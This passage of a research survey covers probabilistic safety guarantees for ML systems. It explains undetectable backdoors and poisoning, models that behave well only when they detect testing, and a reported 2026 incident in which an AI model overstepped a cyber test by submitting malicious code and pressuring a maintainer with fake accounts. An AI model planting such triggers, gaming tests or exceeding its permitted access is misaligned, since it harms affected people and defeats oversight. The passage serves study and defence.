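B concerns every possible input, including those nobody has seen. Suppose one kind of input has a probability of 10⁻⁴ in use and 10⁻⁷ in testing. A sample of 10,000 inputs from use will probably contain at least one, but a million test inputs will probably contain none. We can't tell from these samples whether this kind of input has become 1,000 times as likely or is entirely new. The comparison is even harder for photographs, because two samples have no pictures in common even if they come from the same distribution.

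A developer can know B if only the mix of known groups changes. Suppose 10% of the test drives took place at night, but half of the drives will once the system is in use. If night driving and day driving each stay the same, B is 5. This assumption may be wrong, for example if the new night drives are mostly on wet roads.

### Reweighting and recalibration

If the developer knows how much more or less likely each input has become, they can still use the old samples. They weight each sample by its new probability divided by its old one, as in importance sampling.

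The same weights can correct a conformal prediction. In the earlier car example, the reported range contains the true distance 99.5% of the time by day and 54.5% at night. If the share of night driving rises from 10% to 50%, average coverage falls from 95% to 77%. Recalibrating with a weight of 5 for night-time situations and 5/9 for daytime ones brings average coverage back to 95% if the weights are right. However, only about ten of the 99 calibration points were recorded at night, so the new range depends mostly on those ten. The weighted sample is about as informative as 36 equally weighted points.

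A car that learns the true distance moments later can recalibrate without knowing the weights. For example, it could widen its range by 19 centimetres after every miss and narrow it by 1 centimetre after every success. If the network's errors have an upper limit, the width can't grow or shrink forever, so the success rate must approach 95%, or 19 successes for every miss, for any sequence of inputs. But this is an average over time, and many of the misses may come together, such as on the first icy morning.

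### Monitoring the assumptions

A system can also check during operation whether the assumptions behind its guarantee still hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles. They verified a model of the vehicle in advance, assuming among other things that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its pipeline detector's errors stay within a limit. A strong current or murky water could make these assumptions false, so a monitor for each assumption would estimate the probability that it currently holds.

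Some assumptions matter only in certain situations. While the vehicle detects no obstacle, the guarantee depends on the detector not having missed one, and the accuracy of its distance readings is irrelevant. Once the vehicle detects an obstacle, the guarantee depends on the distance readings instead. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions raises the overall confidence.

Adding up the probabilities that each assumption is false always gives a valid upper bound on the probability that at least one is false. Multiplying the monitors' probabilities would be wrong, because that treats the assumptions as independent, and murky water can break several at once. If each of five assumptions holds with probability 99%, all five hold with probability at least 95%. The probability that the mission is safe is also at least 95%, and may be higher, since a false assumption doesn't always cause an accident.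 But this bound allows a risk of up to 5%, even if the advance verification was a strict proof.

Ruchkin and colleagues give no measured results in their position paper. Their monitors also need calibration, and a monitor calibrated in clear water may be overconfident in murky water. The paper leaves open what the vehicle should do when confidence falls.

### Attackers who choose the input

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from the assumed distribution. If one violating input exists and the attacker knows it, p′ can be 100% however small p was. The attacker's success depends on how hard the input is to find, which is a different quantity from its probability. A random string of ten lowercase letters matches a given ten-letter password with probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, but anyone who knows the password can type it in seconds. Attackers often don't need secret knowledge. For example,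 following an image classifier's gradient can lead them to errors that random noise almost never causes.

One way to account for attackers is to bound the violation probability over a distribution of attacks, as LLMCert-B and C3LLM do for language models. This bound applies to attackers who draw from that distribution. If the bound is 1%, a single random attack has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. But the chance that at least one of 300 independent attacks succeeds can be as high as about 95%, so the operator also has to limit the number of attempts.

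The bound also doesn't cover newly invented attacks. These had zero probability under the tested distribution, so B is infinite. Covering them requires a guarantee that holds for every input in some set, as with randomised smoothing or VALID.

### Hidden triggers

A network's developer can also plant violations. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company builds in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, gets it approved. The company could then sell these changes to applicants. The bank's random tests would find nothing, because applications with these changes almost never occur by chance.

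They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any inspector whose computing time is polynomial. What an inspector can't do depends on whether it may read the network's weights:

| Access | Networks | Assumption | What is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert | Finding any input on which the backdoored network differs from the original |
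| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard | Telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random first-layer weights | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph is hard | Telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one |

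The black-box theorem is much more general than the white-box theorems. It rules out detecting the backdoor by any feasible amount of testing, whatever inputs the tester chooses. An inspector who can read the weights may notice that a backdoor exists, because the construction doesn't hide it, but still can't find an input that triggers it. Under the white-box theorems, the inspector can't even notice the backdoor, but these theorems cover only two simple training methods. In both, the attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers.

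A bound from random samples is still correct. If the bank certifies p ≤ 0.1% for ordinary applications, that bound also holds for the backdoored network, because triggering inputs have negligible probability. But it does not protect the bank against applicants who have paid for the trigger.

The white-box theorems also limit strict guarantees. Suppose one of these training methods normally produced robust networks. A sound verifier would reject the backdoored ones, because a small change to the input can alter any of their decisions. If the verifier ran in polynomial time and certified more than a tiny fraction of the honest networks, its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds, which is infeasible by the theorem. A polynomial-time verifier must therefore reject nearly all the honest networks too. This argument doesn't apply to branch and bound, which may take exponential time. It also doesn't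 apply to networks that are Lipschitz by design, because a fast check of their weights proves a radius within which no backdoor can work.

#### Deeper networks and poisoned data

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction, people without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better than the backdoor, so the key gives the attacker no special power. Their own result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

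In such a network, the trainer can hide a secret vector. Adding it to any input produces a very different input with almost the same output. This could, for example, make the network treat a forbidden item as harmless. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair of inputs in polynomial time. The distributions of honest and backdoored networks have a small total variation distance, so even an inspector with unlimited computing time can hardly tell them apart. Honest networks also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are. Because the later layers are Lipschitz, the backdoor also shows that limiting how fast outputs change doesn't prevent very different inputs from having nearly the same output.

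Many attackers can't choose a network's weights or random numbers and can only add false examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that backdoors planted only through the labels of such examples can't have the same secrecy. If a network can learn which inputs are triggers by training on 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

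Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The result depends on the defender already having examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part if triggers are rare.

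### Defences against hidden triggers

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a form of randomised smoothing removes backdoors that rely on input changes much smaller than the noise it adds. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define this as a game:

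1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a clean function f.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share s of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

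With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if s is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. The defender runs the suspicious function on about 1/(5s) random inputs and uses the outputs to predict the function's output on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output. Each sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no altered input, so most predictions reflect the clean function. For d = 1,000 and s = one in a million, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

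This condition is hard to meet for neural networks, because d is typically at least as large as the number of weights. The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for every class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. No fast defence exists for polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs, both exist.

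Some defences against backdoors are faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all combinations of yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, about one input in a million reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs therefore need 20 tests or more. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a leaf this deep, unless the trigger already reached one in the clean tree. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever an input reaches a very deep leaf. This check takes a single run of the tree.

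#### Removing backdoors by self-correction

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes assumptions about the correct answers instead of about the network. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but errs on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the results. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

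A similar method works if the correct answer is nearly a linear function of n inputs. To find the answer for one input, the method picks two random points on a line through that input, runs the network on both and extrapolates. It repeats this and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, so corrupting the network around one target doesn't help an attacker. Randomised smoothing would fail against that attack because it samples only near the target.

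The number of runs doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labelled data, whereas fitting a new linear function would take at least on the order of n labelled examples. However, extrapolation magnifies errors, so to guarantee an error of at most 1 on every input, the basic method needs a network whose error on most inputs is at most 1/(20n), or 0.0005 when n is 100. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have related methods for polynomials and for certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Tasks such as recognising a face or answering a question are not known to have such a simple structure, so these methods don't yet protect large networks.

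### Models that recognise tests

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when subtle cues suggest that it is in training. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because their defences rely on a randomly chosen trigger. The cues that such a system responds to need not be random.

A system of this kind would break the assumption that test inputs resemble those in use, and the total variation distance τ between the two distributions measures how badly. Suppose a model correctly recognises 80% of test inputs as tests and mistakes 10% of real inputs for tests. Then τ is at least 70%. If the model misbehaved on exactly the inputs it did not classify as tests, it would violate the property on 20% of test inputs and 90% of real ones. Drawing more test inputs would only give a more precise estimate of the 20%. If τ were only 1%, no model's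 violation rate could be more than one percentage point higher in use than in testing, whatever cues it used.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy. This shows that the tests contain recognisable cues, but not that the model would have acted differently without them.

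A July 2026 incident offers better evidence about behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm.

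In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. AISI found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

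These results are evidence against taking the remarks at face value. If the model had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks. The model may not have believed the correction, or it may have produced the justification after deciding to attack. Either way, the experiment does not show that Mythos 5 behaves better when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

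Misplaced confidence in a simulation can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

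In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness of the test explains it, the lower attack rate may not hold in real use.

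Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning runs of the same task to versions with more and fewer signs of a test, then comparing how often the model attacks. Detecting a difference between attack rates of 10% and 20% would take about 200 runs of each version. Even a clear result would apply only to the cues the researchers varied.

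## Bounds for whole systems: aircraft, vehicles and AI agents

A network that steers an aircraft or a car makes many decisions in a row, and its users care about accidents per hour or per mile. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and a verifier has shown that each is wrong with probability at most 10⁻⁶. The chance of at least one wrong decision in an hour is then at most the sum of these bounds, 3.6%. Lowering that to 10⁻⁹ would require a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each decision.

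The 3.6% bound usually overstates the risk of an accident, because the next decision often corrects a mistake before it does harm. But the starting bound of 10⁻⁶ may not hold in use, because each decision affects the next input. If a car drifts left, its camera views the road from an unusual angle, which a bound based on images from a well-driven car doesn't cover. Bounding the risk of accidents therefore requires either a great deal of data from real operation or a model of how the surroundings respond to the network.

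### What operation alone can show

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the first option in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Life-critical aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. Under the zero-violation formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single aircraft, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running at once.

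Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. If each of three programs fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, independently of the others, two of them fail together with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects all three, the probability is at least 10⁻⁸. Ruling out such a rare common cause takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) multiplies failure rates in the same way for a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar. It states that the failures must be independent, but bad weather could easily violate that condition.

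Cars have a less demanding target. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, nearly 300 times the aviation limit. Even so, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

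Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is close to the smaller figure. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 public-road crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that 22% were serious enough to report to the police. It could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies' mileage was not available. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

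| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million | Probably reportable to the police | 64 (1.28 per million miles) | 4.06 per million miles |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 221 million | Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 50 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | over 270 million | Any injury | about 185 | about 1,025 |

(The counts in the last two rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.)

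These numbers are large enough to support clear conclusions about injuries. Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 50. If that benchmark is right, Waymo's long-run rate of serious crashes is at most about 16% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. The 64 crashes in the IIHS study imply a reduction in reportable crashes of between 60% and 76%.

Deaths are still too rare to support such a conclusion. According to Waymo, its fleet had 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or death up to March than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. That leaves about three such crashes, so at most about three were fatal. If none was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if all three were, it is 3.5. Both bounds are above Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers. The low rate of serious injuries suggests a low death rate only if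 the ratio of deaths to injuries is roughly the same for driverless cars as for human drivers.

The record also comes from past software on particular roads. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The company is now adding cities and a new vehicle model, and preparing to test on freeways in Dallas. Strictly, the count should restart whenever the software or the surroundings change. Dalrymple and colleagues add that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

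### Calculating the risk of a taxiing aircraft

A model of the surroundings can replace some of this testing. Corina Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal and colleagues built one in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading angle and its distance from the centreline. A controller steers accordingly, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

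Because nobody can write a formula for the images a camera will take, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran TaxiNet on images with known positions, grouped the positions into a few bands, and counted how often each true band led to each estimated band. Together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement, this table defines a Markov chain, a model that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. Software can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, however small, without simulating any journeys.

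A simplified version shows how errors add up. Suppose the aircraft can be in the centre band, one band away or two bands away, and that one more move outward takes it off the taxiway. At each step, the network is right with probability 90%. If it is right, the aircraft moves one band inward, or stays in the centre if it is already there. Otherwise, the aircraft moves one band outward. Starting from the centre, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 100 steps with probability 9%. Halving the error rate to 5% reduces this probability to 1.2%, because leaving the taxiway takes several errors close together.

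The calculation assumes that errors in successive images are independent once the position is known. Low sun or a wet surface would violate this assumption. Suppose the network is wrong on every image in 5% of journeys and right on every image in the others. The table of error rates would still show 5%, but the aircraft would leave the taxiway on 5% of journeys instead of 1.2%. The images must also represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. A finite number of images gives only approximate error rates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the final probability.

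They also added a guard that checks the network's internal activations for patterns associated with errors. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after several rejections in a row it stops the aircraft. They used the same model to calculate how much the guard lowers the risk of leaving the taxiway and how often it causes an unnecessary stop.

### Safe starting points for three cars

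*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) starts from exact equations of motion instead of measured error rates. In the paper's main example, three cars move at constant speed and can only steer. Each car has two coordinates and a heading, so nine numbers describe the situation. A collision occurs when two cars come within a set distance of each other.

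The backward reachable tube is the set of situations from which cars will collide within a given time, however well they steer. To find it, one can calculate a value for each situation by taking the smallest gap between any two cars during that time, if they steer as well as possible, and subtracting the collision distance. The tube consists of all situations whose value is zero or less. The standard method solves an equation for this value on a grid, but with 100 points for each of the nine numbers that describe a situation, the grid would have 10¹⁸ points. A tool called DeepReach instead trains a neural network to approximate the value, and the approximation also yields a steering rule.

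The approximation has errors, so Lin and Bansal check it by sampling. They take the set of situations whose approximate value is above some level, draw N of them at random, and simulate the cars under the learned steering rule. If k simulations end in a collision, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the share of the set that is unsafe under this rule. The same bound holds for the share that lies in the true tube, because the tube contains no situation from which the learned rule avoids a collision.

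An earlier version of the method certified only sets in which no simulation had failed, so a few errors in the network could rule out large regions. Allowing some failures made the certified set larger. When Lin and Bansal lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%, which tolerates 26 times as many unsafe starting points, the set's volume grew by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81.

They set δ to 10⁻¹⁶, so even if they tried a million levels and kept the best one, the probability that any of the bounds was wrong would be at most 10⁻¹⁰. At this confidence, a guarantee of 99.999% requires about 3.7 million simulations without a failure.

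Lin and Bansal also derived the guarantee from conformal prediction and proved that the two approaches are equivalent. Suppose we rank the simulations by their smallest gap minus the collision distance. If k of them failed, the result with rank k + 1 is positive, so the unsafe share of the set is at most the share that falls below this result. The probability that this second share exceeds ε is

(sum over i from 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

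where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of N simulations. Setting this probability equal to δ gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The bound applies to each encounter, not each hour. If a traffic system handled 10,000 encounters a day from starting points drawn in the same way, a limit of 0.026% would still allow two or three collisions a day. The example also assumes that all three cars follow the learned rule and move exactly as the equations predict. The underlying theory can include disturbances if their maximum size is known.

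### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that developers of robots, medical devices and driverless cars should stop aiming for proofs that cover every situation. They propose proving that

E[f(s)] < θ,

where s is a scenario drawn from the environment, f(s) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise, and θ is an acceptable failure rate. Developers would first prove whatever θ they can, then improve the system and prove a lower one. For θ, He and colleagues mention the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For cars, they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of the respondents in a survey found acceptable. This limit counts crashes per person, so a developer would have to convert it into a rate per mile before testing it.

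He and colleagues base their case against deterministic proof on what they call the curse of dimensionality. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a street or a home, and large networks add further complexity. Proof methods handle this by overestimating what can happen, which often makes the result too cautious to be useful. The researchers know of no driverless car that anyone has proved crash-free in real traffic.

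They have similar doubts about probabilistic methods that rely on an explicit model, such as those that compute reachable sets. One such method finds a set of safe states that the system leaves with probability at most α at each step. It treats every state outside the set as unsafe, although most may be harmless. The bound α also covers only a single step, so the total risk of leaving the set grows over hours of operation. They would rather represent the environment by a distribution of scenarios, such as one produced by a generative AI model, and apply statistics directly to the results.

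This makes each scenario easy to check but does not remove the difficulty that Butler and Finelli described. He et al. acknowledge it as the "curse of rarity", meaning that almost all the data come from uneventful operation. At a limit of 10⁻⁹, a developer has to use simulated scenarios and methods for rare events, so the guarantee depends on how well the simulator reproduces the rarest and most dangerous situations.

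Strict proofs can still be useful for parts of a system that nobody can verify as a whole. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that a driverless car should check while driving whether its assumptions hold and, if they don't, switch to a backup controller with fewer safety requirements. Proving that a simple backup meets these requirements may be feasible even if the main network is far too large to verify.

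### Guaranteed Safe AI

For AI agents that can act in many fields, it is less clear what counts as an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

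For a machine that makes DNA, the specification might forbid sequences that help to produce a pathogen. The world model would then have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. For an AI system that translates a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the new program must behave like the old one. This requires a much simpler world model, which covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

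Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised or standardised tests |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random |
| 4–5 | Searches for failures automatically, using only outputs (4) or also internal states (5) |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
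| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Gives a proof that people can read and check |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. The branch-and-bound algorithm by Boetius and colleagues would reach level 9 for a small network if the input distribution is treated as its world model. Statistical bounds such as Clopper–Pearson do not clearly fit any level, because they can be wrong with probability δ.

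Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because test inputs may differ from real ones and a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

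### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues study a verifier that checks each action just before an agent takes it. The verifier uses a list of rival theories rather than a single world model, and weights each theory by how plausible it was at the outset and how well it has predicted the data.

Suppose there are three theories, which started with equal weights:

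| Theory | Weight after the data | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 9.9% | 20% | 1.98% |
| C | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The weighted average of the predictions is 3%, which would be far too low if B were true. Bengio and colleagues instead use the prediction of a cautious theory, the one whose weight multiplied by its predicted harm is highest. Here that is B, so the verifier assumes a 20% risk.

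They prove that this estimate is eventually an upper bound if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. With enough data, the true theory gets the highest weight. From then on, the cautious theory has at least as high a product as the true one and no more weight, so it must predict at least as much harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed. If C were true in the example, the verifier would not yet have enough data, and its estimate of 20% would be much too low.

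An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions influence what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove a different bound for this case, which holds at every moment with a stated confidence. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting weight.

The verifier therefore ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, the true theory is on this shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is on the shortlist, the highest probability of harm predicted by any shortlisted theory is an upper bound on the true probability.

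In the example, the true theory started with a weight of one third. For 99% confidence, α must be just under 0.33%, which keeps C off the shortlist and gives a bound of 20%. For 99.9% confidence, α must be under 0.033%, which puts C on the shortlist and raises the bound to a useless 100%. A realistic list would contain far more theories, so the true one would start with a much smaller weight and the shortlist would have to include many more implausible theories.

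Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a certain threshold counted as an explosion, which killed the agent and ended the game. Otherwise, the game lasted up to 25 rounds. With a very small α, the verifier rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. Intermediate values gave results similar to those from the simple weighted average. The theorem gives no guarantee for α above 1/1,024. Risk also accumulates over a game, so if every action carried a 10% risk of death, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds.

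The proofs assume that the true theory starts with a nonzero weight and that the verifier calculates all weights exactly, which is infeasible for realistic lists of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the weights, but warn that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The proofs also require someone to provide data about harm. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will favour the theory "harm is what the records show" over the theory "harm is what happened". Until the first successful tampering, both theories fit the data equally well, and a shortlist with a small enough α contains both with high probability. The verifier can therefore block the first attempt if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

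### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. In his view, the most important threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems that are too complex to model rigorously, and nobody could measure their initial state precisely enough. He and colleagues object that approaches based on explicit models, including many that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, tend to be too conservative for complex environments.

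Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for every way a person might react. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

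The first reply is correct, but the guarantee may be weak. In the paper's example, a world model is wrong with probability at most m at each step, so a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − m)ⁿ. With one step per second and m = 10⁻⁶, this bound falls to about 92% after a day. Keeping it at 99.9% for a year would require an m of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and it is hard to imagine evidence for an error rate that low in a model of human behaviour.

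The second reply leaves out that an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. A system could therefore be dangerous without having a model good enough to prove another system safe. The third reply is a convincing defence of making assumptions explicit, since people can then examine and monitor them, but stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

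The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. The world model for translating a program is small, and engineers can check most of it. Dalrymple and colleagues list other modest goals, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. A guarantee that a general assistant never gives harmful advice would need a model of what people do with the advice. For tasks between these extremes, developers can combine precise models of machines with broad limits on human behaviour.

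### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a British programme that Dalrymple founded at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. Every action would have to pass a "gatekeeper" that checked it against a world model. The demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

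ARIA has since changed the plan. It cancelled a competition for a team that would train specialised AI models for the programme. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency did so because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

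The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's total budget is £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight projects that use AI to prove the security of widely used software and hardware. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion.

The new focus favours tasks with small world models, though neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the changes. Strict proofs have already worked for such tasks. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even when it ran on a helicopter.

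The plan still includes the broader aims. The tools are meant to express probabilistic specifications, such as an upper limit on how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing, and to handle systems that contain neural networks. Ammann hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027, and as of May 2026 Ammann had not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.
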